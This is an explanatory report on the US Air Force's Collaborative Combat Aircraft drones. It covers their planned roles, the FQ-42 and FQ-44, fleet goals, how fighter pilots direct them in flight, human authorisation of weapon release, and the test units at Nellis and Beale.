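# US Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft: operational concept, units and pilot workload

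## What Collaborative Combat Aircraft are and how the Air Force plans to use them

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed combat jet that flies with crewed fighters and takes orders from their pilots. The US Air Force is buying two types, the General Atomics FQ-42 Vengeance and the Anduril FQ-44 Fury, and wants at least 500 CCAs in service by 2032. In early December 2026, both were in production and flight testing, but neither had entered operational service. CCAs are semi-autonomous, meaning that onboard software flies the jet and carries out assigned tasks, while a person sets the tasks and authorises any weapon release. Their usual nickname is "loyal wingmen" (Air Force Times, 2026); a wingman is a pilot who flies in support of a formation's leader.

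The best-known military drone, the MQ-9 Reaper, is a slow propeller aircraft that a crew at a ground station flies over a satellite link. CCAs also need people and equipment on the ground, but in combat they take orders from someone in a nearby fighter, and nobody steers them from moment to moment. A separate Air Force project, the Massed Modular Aircraft, is meant to succeed the Reaper. The Air Force plans to have 100 of these aircraft by 2029 and 500 by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Stassis (2026) reported in *Vengeance and Fury* that they should cost less than CCAs.

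Missiles and CCAs both fly into danger without a pilot, but a CCA can release its own missiles and return to fly again. The Air Force has another programme for one-way weapons, a family of cheap cruise missiles meant to overwhelm enemy air defences. DefenseScoop puts the planned purchase at nearly 28,000 over five years. A CCA falls between these missiles and a crewed fighter in price, so it is too expensive to discard routinely but cheap enough that a commander can accept losing some.

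### Why the Air Force wants them

The Air Force wants CCAs partly to make up for its shrinking fighter fleet. It had about 3,939 fighters when the Cold War ended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026), and about 2,200 in 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military’s Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040*. Cost is part of the reason for the decline. Planners call what they want from the CCA "affordable mass", where mass means the quantity of aircraft and weapons a force can bring to a fight.

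The Air Force aims to pay about $30 million per drone, one-third of the price of an F-35, the stealthy fighter it is buying in the largest numbers. The actual price is secret, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, said that it meets or beats the goal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force also hopes to save on upkeep. Drones don't need flying hours to stay proficient as pilots do, so most CCA training could take place in simulators while the aircraft stay on the ground. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) presents this as a possibility, and no unit has yet run a CCA fleet for long enough to confirm it.

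General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force's chief of staff, argued in 2023 that large numbers of CCAs would also fill the sky with targets and force an adversary to decide which ones to shoot at. The enemy would have to use a weapon on each armed drone or risk being attacked by it. For the United States, losing a $30 million drone is far better than losing a fighter and its pilot. But most air-defence missiles cost much less than $30 million, and an enemy with large stocks could keep firing them at drones for some time.

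Distance is the other pressure, especially in the Pacific. Taiwan is some 1,700 miles from the American base on Guam. The F-47, the next crewed fighter, has a published combat radius (how far it can fly out, fight and return) of "1,000+" miles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Reveals Range and Inventory Goals for F-47, CCAs* points out that it could not make that trip without refuelling in the air. A drone can fly ahead of the fighter on the last and most dangerous stretch, so that the formation sees and shoots further forward than the pilot has to go, though this does not shorten the fighter's journey. CCAs could also operate from bases that crewed jets do not use, which would spread the force out and make it harder to attack.

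The case for accepting losses of uncrewed jets is that they help protect crewed aircraft and their pilots. The uncrewed jet goes first into the space that enemy missiles cover, and when officials talk about "survivability", they chiefly mean that of the crewed aircraft. Pilots are scarce. In fiscal year 2024 the Air Force was 1,900 short of the 19,136 it said it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service, and replacing one takes years. Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* (2026) links the programme's expansion to that shortage, to worries about missile capacity and to the losses that a long war with China would bring. Even in the much smaller conflict with Iran, four F-15E fighters were lost in combat in 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

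The Air Force plans to use CCAs alongside crewed fighters, not in place of them. In an October 2025 report to Congress, it asked for 1,558 crewed fighters by 2035 and described CCAs as an addition to them. Congress has so far taken the same view. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House and Senate drafts of the 2027 defence bill both exclude CCAs from the number of fighters the law requires the Air Force to maintain.

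### Planned roles, and the one settled for Increment 1

The Air Force has described using CCAs for air-to-air combat, strikes on ground targets, reconnaissance, finding targets for other aircraft, and electronic warfare, which includes jamming enemy radars and radios. In practice, this would mean drones that carry extra missiles, carry sensors forward, or interfere with the enemy's sensors. One airframe might do more than one of these jobs with different equipment.

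For Increment 1, the first batch, only the missile-carrying role is firm. Aeronautics Magazine reported that the Air Force is tailoring these aircraft to air-to-air weapons delivery in support of air superiority, meaning control of airspace so that friendly forces can operate there. Testing has followed the same priority. The Air Force had completed the programme's first live-fire test by mid-July 2026. In it, a YFQ-44A used an inert AIM-120, the standard American radar-guided air-to-air missile, against a simulated target beyond line of sight. Stassis describes the test as end-to-end, so it is good evidence that the aircraft can perform the sequence leading to a shot. Because the missile was inert and the target simulated, the test doesn't show how a CCA would fare against an opponent who manoeuvres, jams and fires back.

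The Air Force's use of CCAs for sensing and jamming is still only planned. When Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink announced the 500-aircraft goal in September 2026, he said the drones would perform "many of the same missions" as crewed fighters, but he did not say which missions or which batch would perform them. Plans for Increment 2 have also changed. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service thought it might be a more complicated aircraft with stealth technology, but by that autumn Meink was leaning towards something cheaper and simpler, according to *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* (Tirpak, 2025). Officials said then that deciding what they wanted from CCAs could take another year.

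### The two aircraft and the June 2026 orders

In the aircraft's designations, F stands for fighter and Q for an uncrewed aircraft, the number identifies the design, and the final A marks the first version. A leading Y means prototype, so the test aircraft are the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A and the production models are the FQ-42A and FQ-44A. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force designates two Mission Design Series for collaborative combat aircraft* quotes General David Allvin, then chief of staff, on the novelty of giving an uncrewed aircraft a fighter designation, which he conceded "may be just symbolic". Meink added the names Vengeance and Fury in September 2026.

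General Atomics, which also makes the Reaper, based its YFQ-42A on the XQ-67A, an experimental drone designed more for endurance than for speed and agility. Anduril's YFQ-44A, the Fury, began at Blue Force Technologies, a small North Carolina company that Anduril bought in 2023. Anduril has promoted it as a high-performance aircraft for several kinds of mission. Five companies received initial CCA contracts in January 2024, and that April the Air Force kept General Atomics and Anduril. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California in April 2026, and flights of the type stopped for about six weeks until General Atomics had a software fix. Helfrich told reporters that the crash did not affect the production decision.

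That decision came on 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. The Air Force had reopened the contest to all five original bidders and again chose General Atomics and Anduril. The contracts cover final development and the first three production lots, but Helfrich did not say how the companies would split the lots. The split will depend partly on which company delivers faster and in greater numbers. Anduril's first production aircraft left the assembly line in July.

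The Air Force uses separate contracts to buy the drone's mission autonomy, the software that turns a pilot's order into manoeuvres, sensor use and tactics. Six companies are in the supplier pool, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) have funding for a first six-month round of competition. A second round follows, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives summer 2027 as the date for choosing a main supplier. All suppliers must build to a government-owned standard so that one company's software can run on another company's aircraft. Under the unusual licence terms, a supplier earns its full fee only if the software gives pilots a combat capability they find useful.

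### How many, and by when

The oldest fleet figure is 1,000, a planning assumption that Frank Kendall, Meink's predecessor, gave in 2023, based on two CCAs for each of 500 advanced fighters. For the near term, Kendall spoke of ordering more than 100 Increment 1 aircraft within five years, and in mid-2025 officials gave a range of 100 to 150, according to TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. By March 2026 the service was considering larger numbers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. The June contracts came with a goal of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually.

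Three months later Meink set the target of at least 500 in service by 2032. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, called this a step up from recent plans. The first CCAs should enter service before 2030. If the Air Force has about 150 by then, it must add about 350 more in two or three years, or well over 100 a year. By comparison, the Congressional Budget Office expects the Air Force to receive 48 F-35s a year in the 2030s. Funding would also have to rise. The 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million to buy CCAs, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* notes that the documents give no number of aircraft. At $30 million each, that sum would buy about 33. Five hundred would cost $15 billion, or less if the true price is as low as officials hint.

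It is also unclear whether all 500 would be Vengeances and Furies. DefenseScoop took Meink to mean the first CCAs, but his quoted words do not rule out later types. Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft* (2026) reports another figure from the same speech, a goal of 1,000 new autonomous aircraft by 2032. That total matches the 500 CCAs plus the 500 Reaper successors, and is separate from the older ambition of 1,000 CCAs.

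### Which fighters will direct them

Kendall's 500 fighters were 300 F-35s and 200 of a new design then called Next-Generation Air Dominance, according to Rosenberg's *AFA 2024* (2024). They did not include the F-22 Raptor, a stealthy air-superiority fighter, but the Air Force called the F-22 the "threshold platform" for CCAs in its October 2025 report to Congress. In American defence procurement, a threshold is the minimum that a system must achieve, so a CCA must at least work with the F-22. The Air Force described work with the F-35A, F-16, F-15E and F-15EX as "an emerging consideration" in the same report.

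For fiscal year 2026, the Air Force requested about $12.2 million for 142 control kits, essentially tablets and cables, at roughly $86,000 each. TWZ estimated that this would equip nearly every combat-ready F-22. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the F-22 was still the only fighter certain to get CCAs initially.

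The F-22 is going first largely because it is built for air-to-air fighting, as is Increment 1. Sandboxx adds that the Raptor is starting an $11 billion upgrade, which is a convenient time to install new equipment. If ease of integration had been the deciding factor, the F-35 would probably have gone first. The F-22 has older communications, and the strict limits on radio and radar emissions that help keep it hidden have long made it hard to connect with other aircraft. The F-35 is further along, and the Marine Corps has already flown its version with another drone, the XQ-58A Valkyrie.

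The F-47 comes last because it has yet to fly. Boeing won the contract in 2025, after the Air Force had paused the Next-Generation Air Dominance competition, and Air Data News reports that the first flight is expected in 2028. The Congressional Budget Office projects that the first 12 will reach the fleet in 2034, with F-22s staying in service until at least 2039. If the Air Force had waited for the F-47, the first CCAs would have spent years without a controller, so the F-22 does that job until the F-47 takes over.

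The F-35's place in the middle is expected rather than firmly scheduled. According to Aeronautics Magazine, the October 2025 report said only that CCAs would be paired with it "in the future", though official descriptions of the programme routinely name it as a partner. Dividing 500 CCAs among 142 F-22s gives about three and a half each, compared with the two that Kendall assumed, and maintenance keeps many F-22s on the ground at any time. Some of the CCAs would be spares or replacements for losses, but the Air Force seems unlikely to make full use of a fleet that size in 2032, two years before the first F-47s arrive, unless F-35 pilots direct part of it.

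## How a fighter pilot directs an uncrewed aircraft in flight

A fighter pilot directs a CCA by giving it a task, such as patrolling an area or intercepting an aircraft. Public knowledge of the procedure comes from a few test flights, most of which used a surrogate, an existing drone that stands in for a CCA. This is usually the MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics jet that has been used as a surrogate for more than five years.

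### One order, from tablet to manoeuvre

In February 2026, General Atomics announced that an F-22 pilot had ordered an MQ-20 to fly a combat air patrol and engage a simulated threat. On a combat air patrol, an aircraft stays in an assigned area, ready to intercept hostile aircraft. The company did not describe all the equipment, but a similar flight in October 2025 provides most of the missing details. Together, the two tests show how an order gets from the pilot to the uncrewed aircraft.

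The pilot first enters the order on a tablet in the cockpit. In the February test, the pilot used Bashi, a control interface from the software company Autonodyne. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*, the pilot used it to direct tactical manoeuvres, adjust waypoints (the points that mark out a route) and assign the patrol and the engagement. A patrol order must at least specify where the drone should go. It probably also covers height, timing and what to look for, but the companies have not published Bashi's menus.

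The order then has to get from the tablet to the fighter's radio. The F-22's original computers weren't designed to command drones, so the aircraft is getting an extra computing module called GRACE (Government Reference Architecture Compute Environment). GRACE adds processing power and can run programs that aren't part of the jet's usual software, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). In the October 2025 test, the tablet worked through GRACE. This should let engineers improve the drone controls without rewriting the software the fighter depends on.

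A datalink, a radio connection for digital messages, carries the order to the drone. For the October 2025 flight, the electronics company L3Harris supplied a datalink called BANSHEE and two software-defined radios, one for each aircraft. Engineers can reprogram these radios to change how they transmit. A task like "patrol here" fits in a short message, while steering a drone remotely requires a steady stream of control signals in one direction and pictures or flight data in the other. A brief delay that would disrupt remote steering therefore need not disrupt a patrol.

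On board the drone, mission autonomy software converts the task into a route, a speed and a plan for using the sensors. Separate flight software moves the control surfaces and adjusts the engine. The drone flies to its patrol area and waits. When the pilot assigns a threat, the mission autonomy software works out an intercept course and the drone turns onto it. David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business, said the February test showed the software using the MQ-20's own sensors "to make independent decisions". He didn't say which decisions. They could range from choosing a direction of turn to choosing which aircraft to approach, and the difference matters a great deal once the drone carries missiles.

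In the last step, the drone reports back to the pilot. General Atomics said that the MQ-20 and the F-22 exchanged messages, but did not disclose what the drone sent. To decide on the next order, a pilot would need to know at least the drone's position, its fuel and weapons, and what its sensors had found. The pilot can then move the patrol, assign the drone a different threat or let it continue.

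### The standard that separates software from airframe

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a government-owned standard that lets one company's mission autonomy software run on another's aircraft. It does this by standardising the interfaces through which autonomy software exchanges data with the rest of the aircraft, and it includes reference code. A consortium that includes the Air Force developed the standard and a kit that software companies use to build particular behaviours, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. Aircraft makers remain responsible for fitting both the mission software and the flight software into their jets.

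In February 2026, the Air Force announced that A-GRA had worked on both CCA prototypes, with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind software on the YFQ-44A. Officials said in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* that both companies had started semi-autonomous flight testing, although Shield AI described its own work at about that time as system testing ahead of flight demonstrations. Colonel Helfrich argued that the results proved the Air Force was "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". The results are good evidence that one standard can serve two airframes, but each company's software ran on only one of them, so the tests did not show how much work it takes to move software from one aircraft to the other.

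In June 2026 the Air Force chose six software suppliers. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI have first-round funding, while General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman do not. The Air Force can buy software licences from any of the six over six years. The first round was nearly over in early December, and the Air Force then plans to keep one or two of the three funded companies for another six months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By the end of that second round, a company's software must be good enough for initial operating capability, when a unit can first use the system operationally. Anduril could therefore supply the main software for its rival's FQ-42 as well as for its own FQ-44.

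### What people on the ground control

Operators on the ground can also give a CCA tasks, so a fighter pilot does not have to manage it from the moment its engine starts. In a test General Atomics announced in February 2026, engineers switched a YFQ-42A into "autonomy mode" and a ground operator sent it a series of commands through Sidekick, according to DefenseScoop.

In April 2026 Anduril said that a small ground team had used its Menace-T control system to load mission plans into a YFQ-44A, start its automatic taxi and take-off, give it tasks in the air, and collect its data and run checks after landing. The system consists of two portable cases and a rugged laptop.

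The Air Force is running a separate competition for a standard version of this equipment, the portable Command and Control Enclave. On 5–7 August 2026, five companies brought prototypes to an Air National Guard base in Springfield, Ohio. Lieutenant Colonel Gregory Bieler, who manages CCA software and teaming, said the Air Force did not want to hold the trial "behind closed doors or in a vault somewhere", because airmen would not use the equipment that way, according to Coffman's *178th Wing hosts CCA C2E demonstration, accelerates next-generation capabilities*. The evaluators worked outdoors, partly in the rain. They recorded each system's weight, its size when packed on a pallet, and how long it took to power on, connect and send a command. Operators asked for changes to the packing, set-up and connections, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Tests Ground Stations for Commanding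 CCAs, Eyes Contract Next Summer*.

Weight and set-up time matter because of Agile Combat Employment, the Air Force doctrine of dispersing aircraft to small bases and moving them often. A control station that needs its own building would limit the drones to large airfields. After the August trial, the Air Force planned to test the companies' cloud software through the spring of 2027 and choose a company to integrate the system that summer.

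Public accounts contain little about how the ground team hands control of a drone to a fighter pilot. An Air Force spokesperson described the enclave as a set of applications, running on several networks, that would let "the right operator, with the right permissions" operate a CCA. This suggests that a handover means giving one operator permission to command the drone and perhaps withdrawing it from another. The same approach could allow control from elsewhere, such as the E-7 Wedgetail, a radar aircraft whose crew manages air battles. The Air Force has not explained whether the ground team can take a drone back from a pilot, or which order the drone follows if two operators send different ones.

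### Tests with fighters

The October 2025 test was the first known time an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20. It took place over the Nevada Test and Training Range on 21 October, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025), but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls 'CCA Surrogate' Drone from Cockpit* gives the date as 17 October. The drone used General Atomics' own mission autonomy and flew what a company spokesman called a "hypothetical mission". The companies gave few details of the mission.

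General Atomics paid for the flight while competing for the CCA production contract, and announced the result at the opening of the Dubai Airshow. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-22, then said its Skunk Works division had "led and orchestrated" the test, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*. Both companies had reason to present the test favourably, and their disclosures show that the connection worked but not how useful it would be in a fight. The tablet may also be temporary, since John Clark, then head of Skunk Works, said in 2024 that a touch-screen might be the fastest way to begin experiments but "may not be the end state", according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.

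The February 2026 test brought in the Air Force as a partner, used the service's reference autonomy software and had more specific tasks, including the patrol and the engagement. General Atomics called the mission "flawless" but did not publish the flight's exact date, the number of attempts or the behaviour of the simulated threat. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge how hard the mission was.

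A third demonstration, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, linked the MQ-20 to an F-35. Singsit (2026) reported it on 4 June in *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*. The Air Force, Autonodyne and their partners again used the Bashi tablet, this time with a datalink that works beyond line of sight. A direct radio link fails when the curve of the Earth or a mountain comes between the two aircraft. A fighter that can send orders past the horizon could keep a drone much further ahead, where the Air Force most wants its uncrewed aircraft to be.

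Actual CCAs began flying with crewed fighters in the summer of 2026. An F-35A flew in formation with a YFQ-44A in July, and General Atomics' aircraft flew with an F-35A and an F-15E. D'Urso noted that the fighter pilots did not control the drones on these flights. Trials of teamwork between the jets and drones were still to come when Trevithick (2026) described the flights on 21 September in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*. Formation flying helps crews and engineers learn whether a drone can hold its position safely near a crewed jet, but it provides no evidence about how well a pilot can direct one.

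The first test in which a fighter pilot commanded a real CCA took place in early October 2026. Anduril had already rehearsed the connection in software simulations, then with real hardware connected to a simulation, and then on the aircraft itself. An F-22 and a YFQ-44A took off from Edwards and met in the air, according to 曾 (2026), in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, a report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. The F-22 pilot sent the drone an updated mission plan over a tactical datalink and directed it from the cockpit. In its announcement, "F-22 directs Collaborative Combat Aircraft in airborne tactical control demonstration", the Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback calling plays in American football. The pilot gave "high-level tactical directives", and the drone's software carried them out as manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

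This flight is the best public evidence so far that a pilot can direct a CCA from the cockpit, because it used a close relative of the production aircraft instead of a surrogate. It also suggests that in a normal mission, people on the ground might load a plan before the drone takes off, and the pilot might change it after the two aircraft meet. However, the flight involved only one drone, and the Air Force did not report any attempt to jam the link or surprise the pilot with a real opponent.

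A month later, CCAs running Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in a formation of several aircraft and carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range, both for the first time, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). If the drones can divide up a task and keep out of each other's way, a pilot could give one order to the whole group. Otherwise, the pilot has to give each drone its own order and check that the orders do not conflict.

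### Who authorises a shot

The Air Force's stated rule for CCAs is that the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". The rule appears in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the service's announcement of the YFQ-44A's live-fire test over the Mojave Desert in July 2026.

Engineers had prepared for that shot in stages. Early in 2026, the aircraft carried inert missiles without releasing them so that the team could check how it handled with the extra load. The team then tested the datalink between the aircraft and the missile and used a simulation to confirm that the aircraft followed an operator's commands precisely. The Air Force did not identify the operator who authorised the shot. It was probably not a fighter pilot, since the first F-22 flight in control of a YFQ-44A came three months later. The test therefore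 supports the claim that a person can authorise a CCA to fire its weapon, but it does not show whether a pilot can do so while flying a fighter.

General Atomics' aircraft has now reached the same stage. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported on 2 December that a YFQ-42A had launched an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay. An internal launch adds mechanical steps, because the doors must open and the missile must fall clear before it flies away. Carrying missiles inside reduces drag and makes an aircraft harder to detect by radar.

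It is less clear how much the software does between the human decision and the launch. In the July announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said that a CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This could mean that the pilot picks a particular enemy aircraft and approves the shot, and the software then chooses the best moment to launch. It could also mean that the pilot sets conditions in advance, such as an area and a type of target, and the drone fires at whatever meets them. The first reading fits the Air Force's promise much better. Under the second, a person would still have made a decision, but possibly before anyone knew which aircraft the missile would hit.

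Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, makes a similar distinction. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. The AIM-120 uses its own radar for the last part of its flight, but a missile that homes this way can still count as semi-autonomous if a person chose the target.

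The directive permits autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve every shot. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Air Force's promise about CCAs is stricter than the department's policy. It is also easier to change, because the service could relax its own rule for a later version of the aircraft and seek approval under the directive.

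### If the link fails

An enemy will try to jam the datalink, and distance or terrain can also interrupt it. The Air Force has not published what a CCA does when it loses contact. Older drones such as the Reaper normally follow a programmed route until the crew restores the connection, and a CCA's software could do the same or carry on with its last task. Shield AI says its Hivemind software can reroute around no-fly zones, respond to unexpected conditions and complete missions without human intervention. If so, a drone on combat air patrol could keep patrolling or fly home without hearing from the pilot.

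Weapons are harder to direct because the drone can lose contact with its operator. The Air Force says that a human operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times", but no one can command a drone that cannot receive messages. If a person must approve each shot, a drone that loses contact before approval has to hold its fire, even when an enemy aircraft is within range. The original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft be unable, after losing communications, to engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

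That wording would allow the drone to fire at a target the pilot selected before the link failed. This could be risky because the pilot might have learned by then that the target was friendly and be unable to cancel the order. Forbidding such shots would give the enemy a strong reason to jam the link, since doing so would also keep the drone from firing. The Air Force has not said publicly whether it will allow the FQ-42 and FQ-44 to take them.

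## The units at Nellis and Beale

The Air Force has divided the work of preparing CCAs for combat between two units. The Experimental Operations Unit (EOU), at Nellis Air Force Base near Las Vegas, works out how to use the aircraft. The Aircraft Readiness Unit (ARU), which the Air Force wants to put at Beale Air Force Base in northern California, would keep them ready to deploy. The EOU has been flying CCAs since April 2026, but as far as public records show, the ARU was still a plan in early December.

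### How the Experimental Operations Unit works

The EOU began in 2023 as a detachment of the 53rd Wing. The wing tests weapons and tactics for Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's fighter units for war. On 5 June 2025 the wing raised the EOU to the equivalent of a squadron under Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit activated, accelerating Collaborative Combat Aircraft integration* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Kill More, Die Less’* (2025) takes its title from the motto on the unit's emblem.

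The unit tries out ideas in simulators first and then flies real aircraft to check the results. Nellis has a simulation centre where American and allied crews can fight mock air battles, and a large training range for the flights. In a simulator, a crew can repeat the same battle with the drones in different positions and lose any number of them, which is useful when only a few prototypes exist. But a simulation's designers can easily overlook practical problems, such as a slow refuelling hose or a missile that is awkward to load.

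### Edwards, April 2026

Airmen from the EOU first operated a CCA at Edwards Air Force Base in the week of 5–12 April 2026. Anduril flew a YFQ-44A there from its test site in Southern California, and the airmen ran daily flights from a simulated forward base that lacked the facilities of a large airfield. They inspected the aircraft, loaded and unloaded weapons, and assigned its tasks from a laptop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Photographs showed the aircraft flying with inert missiles that looked like AIM-120s. General Atomics' YFQ-42A did not take part because its flights had stopped after the April crash.

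Jensen said that on every flight the person in control was "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot". To arrange this so early, officials combined the authority of Air Force Materiel Command, which runs development tests, with that of Air Combat Command, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. A test wing worked alongside the airmen, and an official photograph shows Anduril technicians sharing the maintenance.

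Anduril said the flights needed only "a handful" of maintainers with a few days of training. If that holds for a whole fleet, maintenance would take far fewer people and much less training than it does for older drones. The evidence so far comes from flying one aircraft over about a week with the manufacturer's staff on hand, and the Air Force did not publish the number of flights or faults.

### Creech, July 2026

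Before flying CCAs again, the EOU practised in the Pacific with the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a drone that Boeing first developed for the Royal Australian Air Force and that is not part of the CCA programme. During the exercise Valiant Shield, the Ghost Bat flew with an F-15EX and took part in a trial of a forward arming and refuelling point, as D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*. At such a point, a ground crew refuels and rearms aircraft away from their main base. This one was on Rota, a small island north of Guam.

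The EOU then took both CCA types to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada from 20 to 24 July. According to an Air Force spokesperson, military operators led the work on the ground and in the air for both aircraft (Rogoway and Altman, 2026, *Fury Loyal Wingman Arrives At Creech AFB For Agile Combat Deployment Trials*). Photographs in *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (The Aviationist, 2026) show airmen refuelling a YFQ-44A and helping to load an inert AIM-120 onto it.

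The exercise at Creech was practice for Agile Combat Employment (ACE), in which a small team arrives at an unfamiliar airfield, refuels and rearms the aircraft, launches them and leaves before the enemy can attack. A CCA suits this in some ways because it needs no cockpit crew and its control station packs into a few cases. But the team still has to bring or find fuel, missiles and spare parts, and both Increment 1 aircraft need a runway.

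In *Air Force tests collaborative combat aircraft at Creech AFB*, the Air Force said that the flights demonstrated "reliability and extended range" and that the drones worked with crewed aircraft in the local airspace, but it gave no figures for either claim. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the chief of staff, said the lessons would influence future operations, but the service did not say what those lessons were.

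Creech is the main American base for Reapers, so it is well equipped. The exercise there is better evidence that airmen can operate both aircraft away from the manufacturers' sites than that they could do so from a bare airstrip. Of the EOU's exercises so far, the one on Rota came closest to wartime conditions in the Pacific, but it did not use a CCA.

### Emerald Flag, December 2026

CCAs set off for Exercise Emerald Flag in Florida as planned. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base, according to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). By 3 December the Air Force had not reported any results.

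The test wing at nearby Eglin Air Force Base has led Emerald Flag since 2020. The exercise combines aircraft and other forces in one large scenario and focuses on the networks that connect them. At an earlier Emerald Flag, an F-15EX crew tested new electronic warfare equipment by searching for a device that imitates an enemy radar, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Emerald Flag returns, combines with Orange Flag*.

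Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the EOU's director of operations, said in September that this would be the CCAs' first large-force exercise. They were to join older and stealth fighters in a mock offensive against enemy air power. Bartlett expected the drones' part to be small. He said flying together builds "intangibles like trust in the CCA", and that such lessons would be as valuable as finding out whether the radio works. A pilot who distrusts a drone will probably keep checking on it, which would take attention away from the fight.

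The journey to Florida was roughly 1,785 miles, slightly more than the distance from Guam to Taiwan, and neither aircraft can refuel in the air. A CCA might therefore manage the trip from Guam to Taiwan one way, but the Florida flight doesn't show that it could fight there and return. The journey also took a good deal of preparation. The Federal Aviation Administration restricts where uncrewed aircraft can fly, and Trevithick and Altman think that crewed aircraft must have escorted the drones. If every long flight needs an escort and special clearances, frequent peacetime practice away from military ranges will be difficult.

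### The argument for an "85% solution"

After the Edwards exercise, Colonel Helfrich defended the early use of CCAs, saying that an "85% solution" in service today is "infinitely better than a 100% solution that never arrives". He argued that the Air Force should accept more risk in operating an unfinished aircraft to reduce the risk of buying the wrong one, or of getting the right one too late.

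Early trials let airmen find problems with loading, transport and repairs that an engineer at a well-equipped test site may never meet. Changes cost less before the factory has built hundreds of aircraft. General Dale White said in February 2026 that the approach also helps officials decide what to ask for in the next batch. At Creech, staff from the Air Force's operational test centre watched the flights to collect data for fielding decisions, much earlier than usual. The prototypes have no pilot on board who could die in a crash, although people on the ground and in nearby aircraft are still at risk.

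The weakness in Helfrich's comparison is that the alternative is usually a better aircraft that arrives a year or two later, not a perfect one that never arrives. The Air Force ordered production in June 2026, before the Creech exercise and Emerald Flag, so fixing any serious fault found in those exercises could mean altering aircraft already on the assembly line. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that some fast-track Pentagon programmes were delayed because they began with technology that needed more time to develop. That is a general finding, not a judgement on CCAs, whose software the Air Force has deliberately kept fairly simple.

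The risk depends on what is missing from the 85%. Commanders can plan around a shorter range or the lack of a jamming device, but if the drone does not behave dependably when the datalink fails, the pilots flying beside it would be in danger. Letting airmen experiment early is therefore much easier to justify than sending the same aircraft to war early, because the EOU can stop an exercise and ask for a repair.

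### Beale as the "preferred location"

On 1 May 2025 the Air Force named Beale as its preferred location for an aircraft readiness unit (ARU), which would provide "combat aircraft ready to deploy worldwide at a moment's notice" (Castillo, *DAF begins ground testing for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, selects Beale AFB*, 2025). Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks Beale to host CCA drone wingmen ‘aircraft readiness unit’* described it as the service's first such unit.

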